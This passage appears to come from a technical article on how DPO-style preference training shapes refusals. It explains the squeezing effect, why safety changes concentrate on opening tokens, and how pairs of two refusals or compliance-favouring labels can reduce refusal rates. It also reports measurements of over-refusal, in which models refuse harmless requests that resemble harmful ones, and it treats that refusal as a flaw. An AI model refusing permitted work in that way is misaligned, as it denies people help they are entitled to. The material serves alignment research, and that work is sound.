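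If every context had its own logits, the chosen answer would still always gain probability, because no downward push acts in its contexts after the two answers split. A real network computes the logits for all contexts with the same parameters, so a push in one context also changes others. Through these shared representations, training can lower the probability of even the chosen answer.

### The squeezing effect

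After "I would", the downward push lowers the logit of "check" by $s(1-p_{\text{check}})$ and raises every other logit by $s$ times that token's probability, so the most likely of those other tokens gets the largest rise. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. Pushing down an unlikely option moves probability to the option that was already most likely, and much of that probability can come from options that training never targeted.

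To see the size of the effect, suppose the model gives the following probabilities after "I would", and training pushes down "check" with a step size of 5. The numbers are invented, and the step is again far larger than a real one.

| Next token | Possible continuation | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look | in her bag (harmful) | 0.70 | +3.50 | 0.971 |
| ask | her about it (safety advice) | 0.20 | +1.00 | 0.023 |
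| wait | a few days (other) | 0.09 | +0.45 | 0.006 |
| check | her drawer (harmful) | 0.01 | −4.95 | 0.000 |

The probability of "look" rose by 0.27, and nearly all of that came from "ask" and "wait", because "check" had only 0.01 to lose. If that 0.01 had been shared among the first three tokens in proportion to their probabilities, they would have ended at about 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09.

In this context, lowering the probability of one harmful wording has made another more likely and almost eliminated the safe continuation. The opening "I would" has also become less likely, because training lowered its probability at the point where the two answers diverged. But that probability must fall by more than 27% before harmful completions that begin this way become less likely overall.

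Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), explains the effect through the denominator of the softmax. A token becomes less likely if its own logit falls or if other logits rise, which enlarges the denominator. The exponential function is steepest where it is largest, so raising the top logit enlarges the denominator most. In the example, the log probability of "check" rises at a rate of 0.99 with its own logit and falls at a rate of 0.70 with the logit of "look". The gradient changes each logit in proportion to these rates, so it raises "look" about 70% as much as it lowers "check".

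For small steps, a simple rule determines which options gain. When training pushes down option $y$, another option $i$ gains probability only if

$$p_i > \sum_j p_j^2 - p_y$$

The sum of squares is large when a few options hold most of the probability. In the example it is 0.538, so the threshold is 0.528 and only "look" exceeds it. Pushing down something the model rarely writes, as here, therefore concentrates probability. If training had instead pushed down "look", which the model often writes, probability would have spread out, because the threshold would have been negative (0.538 − 0.70) and all the other tokens would have gained. With the same step size of 5, "look" would have fallen to 0.183, and "ask" would have risen to 0.638, "wait" to 0.166 and "check" to 0.012.

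Ren and Sutherland prove two results for a softmax layer on top of fixed features. The option that training pushes down always loses probability, and the most likely of the others always gains some. They describe their other findings as trends. The squeeze tends to be stronger when the distribution is more peaked and when the option being pushed down is less likely. Both conditions are common in preference training. A language model usually puts most of the probability on a few of its many thousands of tokens, and the rejected answers often come from people or other models, in wording it would seldom produce.

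The proof covers only the push down on the rejected answer. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the push up on the preferred answer cancels the push down's side effects when both act in the same context, as they do for one-token answers. They expect squeezing to dominate when the contexts differ, but leave a full analysis of the interaction to later work.

### How the pushes spread in a real network

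To follow a step's effect on any other text, Ren and Sutherland divide it into three factors. Leaving out the sum over tokens, the change in the log probabilities for a text $o$ is approximately

$$-\eta\, A_o \big[ K_{o,w}\, G_w - K_{o,l}\, G_l \big]$$

$G_w$, for the chosen answer, and $G_l$, for the rejected answer, each contain the weight $\beta(1-\sigma(u))$ and the gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token. $K$ measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits for one text also moves them for another. $A_o$ converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities.

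Handwritten digits illustrate the role of $K$. When a network learns to label an image of a 4, it also gives the label "4" more probability for images of 9s that look similar, and hardly changes its predictions for dissimilar images. Similarly, training a language model on one answer changes the probability of similar answers more than that of dissimilar ones. The analysis assumes that the relative strength of these influences stays fairly stable during training, and Ren and Sutherland's measurements on digits and language models support this assumption.

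They then tested the account on language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families. They trained the models on 5,000 preference pairs from either Anthropic-HH, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, or the more general UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log probability of the chosen and rejected answers, of ChatGPT's rewordings of both, and of unrelated or scrambled text.

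During SFT on the chosen answers, the probability of those answers rose throughout. The probability of similar texts, including the rejected answers, rose a little at first and then fell, while that of scrambled text fell from the start. This fits the formula. Training on the chosen answers also raises the probability of similar texts, but this effect fades as the chosen answers become more likely. Because the total probability is fixed, other texts must lose probability as the chosen answers gain it.

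Under DPO, by contrast, the margin between the chosen and rejected answers kept widening, but in general both lost probability, the rejected one faster. The effect spread to rewordings that had not appeared in training, with rewordings of the chosen answers losing probability more slowly than rewordings of the rejected ones. The chosen answers lost probability more slowly than their own rewordings, and the rejected answers lost it faster than theirs. In some runs the chosen answer's probability rose before it fell.

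With every tracked answer declining, the probability had to be going somewhere else. To find out where, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely token at every position in each chosen answer. The summed log probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. SFT had raised the log probability of the chosen answers by less, from −130 to −90. Since the chosen answers were losing probability under DPO, most of the gain must have gone to other tokens. The top token can change during training, so the sum measures how concentrated the predictions became rather than how the probability of any one answer changed. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

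Two further experiments varied the conditions for squeezing. In the first, the other answers declined faster during DPO after longer SFT on the chosen answers, as the theory predicts for a more peaked starting distribution. In the second, SFT covered both the chosen and rejected answers, so DPO no longer had to push down unlikely text. The tracked answers then declined more slowly, and the log probability of the top tokens fell at the start of DPO instead of rising.

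The second change also affected quality. Before DPO, the model with the extra SFT won about 47% of comparisons with an ordinary one, whether ChatGPT or Claude 3 judged. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to ChatGPT and 60% according to Claude. This supports the explanation, although the extra SFT also exposed the model to more text. For refusal training, the same recipe would mean first teaching the model to write the harmful completions. The win rates also don't measure how often either model refused.

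The experiments in this line of work also cover only small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, as Ren notes. Other ways to limit the downward push change the training objective.

### Why change gathers on the opening words

Every answer passes through the first position, so a change there can redirect all of them. Suppose a model starts its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal opening, such as "I can't", 15% of the time. After such an opening it goes on to give harmful content in 2% of cases, and after any other opening in 90%. The total probability of a harmful completion is then

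$$0.15 \times 0.02 + 0.85 \times 0.90 = 0.768$$

If training raises refusal openings to 0.98 and changes nothing else, the total becomes

$$0.98 \times 0.02 + 0.02 \times 0.90 = 0.038$$

Harm falls from 76.8% to 3.8%, although the rate of harm after the other openings is still 90%. These numbers are also invented. To achieve the same reduction without changing how likely each opening is, training would have to lower that 90% to about 4% in a great many contexts.

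The KL penalty doesn't require training to change only the openings. The ideal RLHF distribution can be calculated with one reward for all harmful completions and a higher one for everything else. If beta is chosen so that total harm again falls to 3.8%, the probability of a refusal opening rises only to 0.61, and harm after other openings falls from 90% to about 10%. This distribution's divergence from the reference model is 1.26, compared with 1.76 when only the openings change. It also makes safe answers that begin in other ways more common, whereas changing only the openings removes most of them. Any concentration of change on the opening words must therefore come from the data and the training steps.

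Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for this concentration in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-IT, two models of that period. They compared each with its base model through the per-token KL divergence. At position $k$ of an answer this is

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \ln \frac{\pi(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

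where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $y_{<k}$ is the answer up to that position. It measures how differently the two models would continue the same text.

Qi and colleagues computed the divergence between safety-trained models and their base models along harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions. In both model families, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later, so once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model would continue it much as the base model would. The answers came from another model, and a safety-trained model would rarely write them. The measurement therefore shows how little training had changed the model's predictions in contexts it seldom reaches. It doesn't show how the total divergence is split across token positions, which would require answers sampled from the trained model.

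A second experiment tested whether the opening alone could account for safe behaviour. The safety-trained models nearly always opened the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. Qi and colleagues forced the base models to begin with such phrases and let them continue freely. The most effective opening, "I apologize, but I cannot", reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. With other refusal openings, the share for Llama-2-7B was between 5.4% and 16.4%. Pretraining had evidently taught the base models how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making them start one.

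Qi and colleagues attribute the concentration to the training data. People who write example answers for SFT don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful openings it could learn to recover from.

DPO differs because its rejected answers do contain such beginnings. But in those contexts, training pushes down the particular next token of the rejected text, and no chosen answer shows how to return to a safe response. When beta is low, changing the opening is also not enough to bring the loss close to zero. In the example above, treating each kind of opening as a single token, the change in openings raises the chosen-to-rejected ratio by a factor of 278. At a beta of 0.1, this reduces $1-\sigma(u)$ only from 0.50 to 0.36. Training therefore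 continues to push down the later tokens of the harmful completion, which can shift probability to other harmful wordings.

### A gradient argument for shallow change

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace the concentration to the gradient. They start from autoregressive consistency, their term for a language model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. They make the strong formal assumption that, beyond some position in the answer, the base model gives each next token in the training text a probability of almost 1, whether the text is a refusal or a harmful completion.

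Because of the softmax, the push on a token's own logit, whether up or down, is proportional to $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.99 receives a ninetieth of the push on one with a probability of 0.10. Under the assumption, later tokens therefore contribute almost nothing to the gradient of either SFT or DPO, and the first step mainly changes the opening. The later tokens remain nearly certain, so the next step also mainly changes the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove by induction that the later predictions stay close to the base model's over a fixed number of steps. The proof requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of steps, so it covers only a limited total amount of training.

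Real models satisfy the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They consider this high for ordinary language, which allows many wordings, and present it as support for a softer version of the assumption.

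The push on a single later token isn't negligible. At a probability of 0.5, it is still more than half as large as the push on an opening token at 0.10, and an answer has far more later tokens than opening ones.

These pushes may still largely cancel across examples. In any given context, the average upward push moves the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training text. If refusals in the data continue after "I cannot" much as the base model would continue them, the average push is close to zero, even when no single token is nearly certain. The opening is different because the training answers always begin with a refusal and the base model's answers often don't. The experiment with forced openings makes cancellation after the opening plausible, since base models already continued refusals safely, but it didn't compare the wording of those continuations with the training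 data.

### Measurements on newer models

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-0.6B with a copy of itself that had an extra safety instruction in its prompt. It measured a symmetric version of the per-token KL divergence between the two along the model's own answers to 500 harmful prompts. The divergence spiked within the first 10 tokens and declined after position 30. It was especially high for words that open a compliant answer, such as "Here", "Sure" and "Certainly", and for formatting marks that introduce a structured reply.

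The comparison shows where a safer version of the model would answer differently, not what preference training changed. It suggests that training isn't the only cause of the early concentration, since an instruction in the prompt produces it without changing the parameters.

Fu and colleagues also found that SFT on the model's own safe answers left a substantial gap between the model and the instructed copy throughout the answer, including the opening. They argue that SFT spreads training too evenly across the answer, because its loss weights every position equally. Lyu and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about SFT, but the claims concern different quantities. A loss can weight all positions equally and still produce larger gradients at the opening. Fu and colleagues also measured the gap that remained after training, which doesn't show how much training had already reduced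 it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, measured the change by token instead of position. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's safe answers to harmful questions. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how much more probability this model gave it than the base model did, averaged over all positions. The 50 tokens with the largest differences included "I", "cannot", "but", "provide" and the comma.

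They then added 5 to the logits of these 50 tokens at every step while the base model wrote its answers, which multiplies each token's odds relative to the rest of the vocabulary by about 148. The share of harmful answers fell from 33.5% to 0.5%. With the same boost to random tokens, it was 35.0%, so the choice of tokens mattered. But a constant boost of this size could also make the text incoherent, and incoherent answers would count as harmless. The experiment shows that a few tokens have great influence, but it doesn't show that they must come first, because the boost applied throughout the answer.

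None of these measurements isolates DPO. Qi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues compared base models with their fully post-trained versions, and Fu and colleagues changed the prompt or used SFT. For DPO in particular, the case for early concentration rests on the gradient argument and on the need to generate an answer's opening before the rest of it.

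## Choosing the preference pairs, and how refusal training can increase compliance

To train refusals with preference pairs, a developer has to decide what the two answers are, who or what writes them, and which prompts to include. Marking refusals as the better answers is not enough to make them more likely. Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse harmful prompts. Most of their pairs contained two refusals, and the model's refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

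### "No", "Never" and "Yes"

Before this experiment, Razin and colleagues looked for the same kind of reversal in a much simpler setting, training on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model would say it. A short round of SFT taught the model to reply with one word, such as "No" or "Never" if the statement claimed that the ends justify the means, and "Yes" or "Sure" if it didn't. They then ran 100 steps of DPO, with a beta of 0.1, on each of ten prompts separately. They kept only the runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training can't explain the results.

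Training OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 on average. Five steps into training, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40, and "Yes" was among the three fastest-rising tokens in all eight stable runs. But by step 25, the token that had gained the most was lower-case "no" with a space in front, which the model treats as a separate token from "No".

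The reversal was weaker in the other models. In Gemma-2B, "No" had gained the most probability after five steps, and forms of "yes" were among the top three in only a few runs. When the two answers had opposite meanings, the chosen token often lost probability too, but to variants of itself. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 and moved it to other spellings of the word. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

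In the earlier calculation for one-token answers, the chosen token always gained probability because each token's logit could change independently. In a real model, each logit is the inner product of the hidden embedding, which all tokens share, and a vector specific to that token. Training changes both. Razin and colleagues prove that if the hidden embedding stayed fixed, training on a single pair of one-token answers could never lower the chosen answer's probability. Displacement in this setting therefore requires the hidden embedding to change.

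### Three answers that depend on one number

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a harmful prompt, each with logit $b + wh$. Each answer has its own fixed values of $b$ and $w$. All three share the number $h$, which stands in for the hidden embedding and might encode how dangerous the prompt is.

| Answer | Role in the pair | b | w |
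|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusal | Chosen | 3 | 1 |
| Long refusal | Rejected | 0 | 2 |
| Compliance | Not in the pair | 1 | −1 |

The margin is $(3 + h) - 2h = 3 - h$, so training can widen it only by lowering $h$.

| h | Margin | DPO loss at beta 0.1 | Short refusal | Long refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| −1 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.495 | 0.009 | 0.495 |
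| −2 | 5 | 0.55 | 0.119 | 0.001 | 0.880 |

The loss improves throughout, while compliance rises from under 2% to 88%. Both refusals depend on a high $h$, but the rejected one depends on it more. Lowering $h$ therefore lowers the rejected refusal's score more than the chosen one's, and the loss measures only this difference. It also raises the score of the compliant answer, the only one with a negative $w$.

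The short refusal first gains a little probability from the long one, peaking at 0.884 when $h$ is about 0.56, and then declines. A developer who checked the chosen answer's probability at the peak would see no sign of the damage.

If the pair instead prefers the short refusal to compliance, the margin is $2 + 2h$, and training changes direction and raises $h$. At $h = 2$, the short refusal has probability 0.730, the long refusal 0.268 and compliance 0.002. The chosen answer has again lost probability, but the displacement is benign because the probability went to the long refusal.

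The example is deliberately restrictive. Real training can also raise $b$ for the chosen answer, and the outcome depends on which parameters change most. For one-token answers, Razin and colleagues derive a general rule, in which $W_z$ is the vector belonging to token $z$, and $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the vectors for the chosen and rejected tokens. Apart from an amount that is the same for all other tokens, the log probability of $z$ changes in proportion to

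$$W_z \cdot (W_+ - W_-)$$

In the example this is $w \times (1 - 2)$, which is positive only for compliance. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes much of what the two words share, and the remaining direction may be largely unrelated to "No". In Gemma-2B, the component of the difference along the "No" vector had a length of only 0.16, compared with 3.14 for the perpendicular component.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

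For the main experiment, Razin and colleagues took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests that a safe model should decline. They used about 370 for training and held back the rest. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always marked a refusal as preferred over a non-refusal, and used a general-purpose reward model to choose when both answers were of the same kind.

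Because the models already refused most of these prompts, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After one pass of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on the held-out prompts. The log probability of the chosen answers fell by an average of 59 for Gemma and 48 for Llama.

One prompt asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama's answers declined in a sentence and offered to help with something else, so the pair contained almost no information about safety, and after training Llama wrote the email.

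Razin and colleagues also trained the models separately on the pairs with two refusals and on the pairs with two non-refusals, and refusal rates fell in both cases. The three-answer example explains the fall with two refusals but not with two non-refusals, since probability displaced from a compliant answer could just as well have gone to refusals. Breaking ties at random instead of with the reward model gave similar results, so the reward model's ranking of the answers is unlikely to be the cause.

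### A score for the similarity of two answers

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. The model produces one hidden embedding before each token of an answer. Let $H_+$ be the sum of these embeddings for the chosen answer and $H_-$ the sum for the rejected one. The score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_+ \cdot H_- - \|H_+\|^2$$

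The first term estimates how much lowering the rejected answer's probability also lowers the chosen answer's, and the second estimates how much training on the chosen answer raises its own probability. A high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. In an invented example where the sums have two components, the chosen answer is a refusal with $H_+ = (3, 1)$. The score is 13 − 10 = 3 if the rejected answer is another refusal with $H_- = (4, 1)$, and 7 − 10 = −3 if it is a harmful completion with $H_- = (1, 4)$.

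The full theory multiplies each inner product of embeddings by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions, and CHES simplifies it by setting every coefficient to 1. Razin and colleagues found that on average just over 69% of the coefficients were positive, so the approximation is rough, but it predicted displacement well. They sorted the pairs in two general preference datasets by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers lost more log probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log probability in the lowest group. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict displacement in this way.

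Length complicates the use of CHES on safety data. For Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between embeddings of different answers were positive, so a pair with a long rejected answer tends to score high because that answer adds more terms. If every inner product had the same value $c$, a 10-token refusal paired with a 200-token harmful completion would score $2{,}000c - 100c = 1{,}900c$. The plain score could therefore flag exactly the pairs that a developer wants to keep. For the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version, which generally gave higher scores to pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals than to pairs with one of each.

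Razin and colleagues then trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, or about 18 pairs per model. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and they rose more than when all the pairs were kept and an SFT term was added to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. A small dataset also means few updates, which could limit the damage on its own but wouldn't explain why refusals became more common.

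The log probability of the chosen answers still fell after this filtering, by 46 for Gemma and 28 for Llama. In the three-answer example, the chosen wording also becomes less likely when compliance is the rejected answer, but refusals as a class become more likely. A developer who monitors only the log probability of the chosen answers can't distinguish this result from the harmful one.

A further comparison used answers from other models. For every prompt, the chosen answer was one that humans had labelled a refusal, and the rejected answer was one they had labelled a non-refusal. Training on these pairs raised the log probability of the chosen answers, and refusal rates did not collapse. This suggests that a developer who can pair a refusal with a non-refusal may not need to score the answers.

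### Later evidence

Few studies have directly tested preference pairs in which both responses are refusals on newer models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still uses the Gemma-2B-IT result to illustrate the problem. The original experiment covers two models of up to 8 billion parameters and a few hundred prompts, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

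There is more evidence on pairs that contrast safe with unsafe answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, took base models from eight families, including Qwen-3, Gemma-2 and OLMo-3, gave them the same SFT, and then ran DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels the safety of both answers in each pair. Harmful answers became much rarer. They tracked the probability of the chosen answers for Gemma-2, and it fell a good deal during training. Displacement therefore occurred alongside a large gain in safety, as in the version of the three-answer example where compliance is the rejected answer. However, over-refusal increased and the quality of ordinary answers declined.

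Cherednichenko and Klypa also tested SafeDPO, which uses the safety labels to repair the data. It swaps the two answers if the chosen one is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. It keeps pairs in which both answers are safe, including pairs of two refusals, the kind of pair that Razin and colleagues found harmful.

Filtering can also worsen results outside safety. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) applied CHES to UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and trained Llama-3-8B on the remaining pairs. Keeping half of the pairs gave worse results than keeping 90%. A model can learn about quality from pairs of similar answers, even if those pairs are poor material for teaching refusal.

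### Preference data that rewards compliance

In the SORRY-Bench experiment, refusals won every comparison with a non-refusal. Safety can also decline because the labels favour harmful answers. Bhalla and colleagues found such labels in Dolci, the open dataset behind Olmo 3. They used it to train four Llama and Olmo models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with DPO. All four complied with harmful requests more often than the SFT models they started from. In one example, the SFT model refused and redirected the user, while the DPO model did much of what the user asked and added disclaimers.

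To look for a cause, Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or style. They recorded which features were active in the chosen and rejected answers, grouped pairs on similar subjects, and looked within each group for features that were unusually common in the chosen answers. They found that Dolci contains a number of pairs that teach a model to comply with unsafe requests, and propose that these pairs weakened the safeguards.

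Pairs that favour a harmful completion over a refusal are unsurprising, because the chosen answer usually came from the stronger of two models. When that model complied with a harmful request and the weaker one refused, the harmful completion could be chosen.

The method predicted behaviour well. Across groups of features, the preference for a feature in the data explained 90% of the variation in how much more or less the feature appeared after DPO (R² = 0.9). For predictions about particular kinds of prompt, the figure was 58%. Most of these features are unrelated to safety, so the 90% figure supports the method in general more than it supports the explanation for the lost refusals.

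Removing the suspect pairs is a more direct test. Bhalla and colleagues wanted more refusals of harmful requests without more refusals of harmless ones. Filtering did not consistently achieve this, and a change to the reward came closer. The pairs may therefore be only part of the cause, or the filter may have missed some of them. The DPO models also refused fewer harmless requests than the SFT models did, so DPO on Dolci reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. A model can learn to refuse less from thousands of ordinary pairs with helpful chosen answers, as well as from a few harmful pairs.

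### The model's own answers or outside text

The pairs in the SORRY-Bench experiment were so similar because the models wrote both answers. Using text from other sources makes it easy to pair a refusal with a harmful completion, but the model may be very unlikely to write that completion itself. Lowering the probability of such text produces the squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe, and the probability can shift to other harmful wordings.

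A developer can avoid both problems by sampling many answers from the model and pairing a refusal with a non-refusal. If a model refuses a certain prompt 85% of the time, two samples have only a 26% chance of including one of each. With 50 samples, the chance of at least one of each is over 99.9%. For a model that refuses 99% of the time, the two figures are 2% and 39%, so even this method finds fewer usable pairs as the model becomes safer.

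Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, sampled 50 answers per prompt and used one model to score them for helpfulness and another to score them for harm. The chosen answer was a safe one that did well on both scores, and the rejected answer was the most harmful one. They discarded prompts for which they had no safe answer. For comparison, they trained on the original pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table gives the share of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, directly after DPO and after further SFT on ordinary instructions.

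| Model | Dataset pairs, after DPO | Own samples, after DPO | Dataset pairs, after further SFT | Own samples, after further SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 66.3% | 58.1% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna | 7.6% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 45.8% |
| Mistral | 0.1% | 0.2% | 75.4% | 71.3% |

Preference training on their own samples immediately reduced harmful answers from Alpaca and Vicuna, while Mistral already gave almost none. After further SFT, all three models were slightly safer if they had been trained on their own samples, but most of the protection was lost either way. The comparison also changes both the source of the answers and the rule for selecting them. The dataset's answers for these prompts already came from an Alpaca model, so Alpaca's improvement is probably due more to the selection rule than to the source.

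### Bare refusals or safety advice

A developer can use either a bare refusal or safety advice as the chosen answer. Yuan and colleagues describe a reward for GPT-5 that favours advice because it multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. With invented scores, a bare refusal might get 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10, safety advice 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57, and a harmful completion 0 × 0.9 = 0.

Preference pairs that express the same ranking can have different effects. A pair that prefers safety advice to a harmful completion teaches the model about a class of answers missing from pairs that use bare refusals. A pair that prefers safety advice to a bare refusal is riskier, because both answers withhold the harmful content and may depend on the same internal signal. The three-answer example involves the same situation, with a short refusal in place of the advice. Zhang and colleagues' selection rule sometimes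 creates such pairs, because it falls back on an unhelpful answer when none of the 50 samples is harmful. The table shows no sign of a collapse, but its results don't isolate the effect of these pairs.

Zhang and colleagues also object that models learn stock refusals as isolated habits. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful prompts began with "I cannot provide information". In an SFT experiment, a model learned to answer every harmful prompt with a fixed refusal about as quickly as with an unrelated sentence, reproducing either almost perfectly within about 100 steps.

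Zhang and colleagues also compared the gradients from different target answers to the same four harmful prompts, looking only at the matrix that turns hidden embeddings into logits. The gradient's length was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, and 7.3 for natural answers, which explained why the particular request was harmful and offered an alternative. The gradient for natural answers was also almost at right angles to the one for the fixed refusal. Natural answers were already fairly likely under the model, so learning them required much less change to the matrix. They caution that the measurement doesn't separate the effect of likelihood from those of length and relevance to the prompt.

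The kind of refusal used in training also affected safety. After SFT on 9,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful prompts, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 41.9% of the AdvBench requests when trained on fixed refusals and 35.1% when trained on natural ones. Further SFT on harmless instructions raised these rates to 79.8% and 60.6%.

Zhang and colleagues found usable harmful content in 20.8% of answers from the model trained on natural targets and 23.5% from the model trained on fixed refusals, even though longer safe answers leave more room for harmful detail. The two models refused harmless requests at similar rates, so better-worded safe answers did not reduce over-refusal.

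### How refusal spreads to harmless prompts

A pair on a harmful prompt also changes the model's answers to other prompts. The simplified theory of Razin and colleagues, in which only the token vectors are common to all prompts, makes it possible to calculate the effect for one-token answers. Suppose a harmful prompt $x'$ has a pair that prefers a refusal to compliance. One DPO step on this pair changes the log-odds of refusal over compliance on another prompt $x$ by approximately

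$$2\,\eta\,\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(u)\big)\; h_x \cdot h_{x'}$$

where $h_x$ and $h_{x'}$ are the hidden embeddings of the two prompts. Nothing in the formula depends on whether $x$ is harmful. A question about how to kill a stuck computer process will move towards refusal if its embedding resembles that of a question about killing a person.

Pairs that favour a helpful answer over a refusal on a harmless prompt push the model away from refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the inner product is 0.8 between prompts of the same kind and 0.6 between a harmful prompt and a harmless one that resembles it. At the start of training, when all pairs have the same weight, 400 harmful pairs push each harmless prompt towards refusal by 400 × 0.6 = 240 units. Adding 300 harmless pairs cancels this, since 300 × 0.8 = 240. Harmful prompts still move towards refusal, by 400 × 0.8 − 300 × 0.6 = 140 units.

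If the two kinds of prompt are more alike, with an inner product of 0.75, the developer needs 375 harmless pairs, and the remaining push on harmful prompts is only about 39 units. The number of harmless prompts needed therefore depends on how well the model distinguishes them from harmful ones. Harmless prompts on unrelated subjects are less useful. If their inner product with the prompts at risk were 0.3, the first case would require 800 of them instead of 300.

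Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, measured this kind of spread in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They computed SFT loss gradients for harmful prompts with refusals, plainly harmless prompts with helpful answers, and harmless prompts that look risky. The gradients for harmful prompts were very similar to one another and lay mostly along a few directions, so their effects add up over many steps. The gradients for plainly harmless prompts had little in common with those for harmful prompts.

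For the risky-looking prompts, Chen and colleagues computed two gradients each, one with the correct helpful answer as the target and one with a refusal. The gradients from harmful prompts were more similar to those with the refusal. If $g_{\text{refuse}}$ and $g_{\text{help}}$ are these two gradients and $\bar{g}$ is the combined gradient from harmful prompts, a small training step on the harmful prompts changes the log-odds of refusing the harmless prompt by about

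$$\eta\,(g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{help}}) \cdot \bar{g}$$

The measured similarities suggest that this is usually positive. Each harmful example can therefore make the model slightly more likely to refuse the harmless prompt, even when all the training labels are correct.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the model's internal representations of the prompts. Harmful and risky-looking prompts were easy to tell apart at layer 13 but overlapped increasingly in later layers, closer to the output. The researchers suggest that this overlap makes it harder for the model to distinguish the two when it answers. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences in other dimensions, so the gradients are stronger evidence.

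These are SFT gradients, but one of the two terms in the DPO gradient pushes towards the chosen refusal in the same way. The other term lowers the probability of complying with the harmful prompt, and by the formula for one-token answers it also raises the odds of refusal on similar prompts. This is consistent with the increase in over-refusal that Cherednichenko and Klypa found after DPO.

If a stock refusal such as "I can't help with that" is the chosen answer for harmful prompts and the rejected answer for harmless ones, training both raises and lowers the probability of the same words. Razin and colleagues show that such contradictory pairs lower the probability of the chosen answer. Using safety advice written for the particular harmful prompt as the chosen answer reduces the conflict, because the harmless pairs can then lower the probability of the stock refusal without directly lowering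 that of the advice.

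## Choosing the training objective

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so a good model and a useless one can reach the same loss. Researchers have proposed many other objectives that also control whether the chosen answer gains probability or how far the rejected one falls. Most still act only on the two answers in the pair, so the probabilities of all other answers depend on how the model generalises.

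### The balance between the two pushes

*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes these objectives in a common form. A training step on a pair pushes the probability of the chosen answer up with strength $d_w$ and that of the rejected answer down with strength $d_l$. The objective determines only these two numbers. In DPO, both equal $\beta(1-\sigma(u))$.

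Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities. In a small step, the log probabilities change in proportion to

$$\text{chosen: } d_w \|s_w\|^2 - d_l\, s_w \cdot s_l \qquad \text{rejected: } d_w\, s_w \cdot s_l - d_l \|s_l\|^2$$

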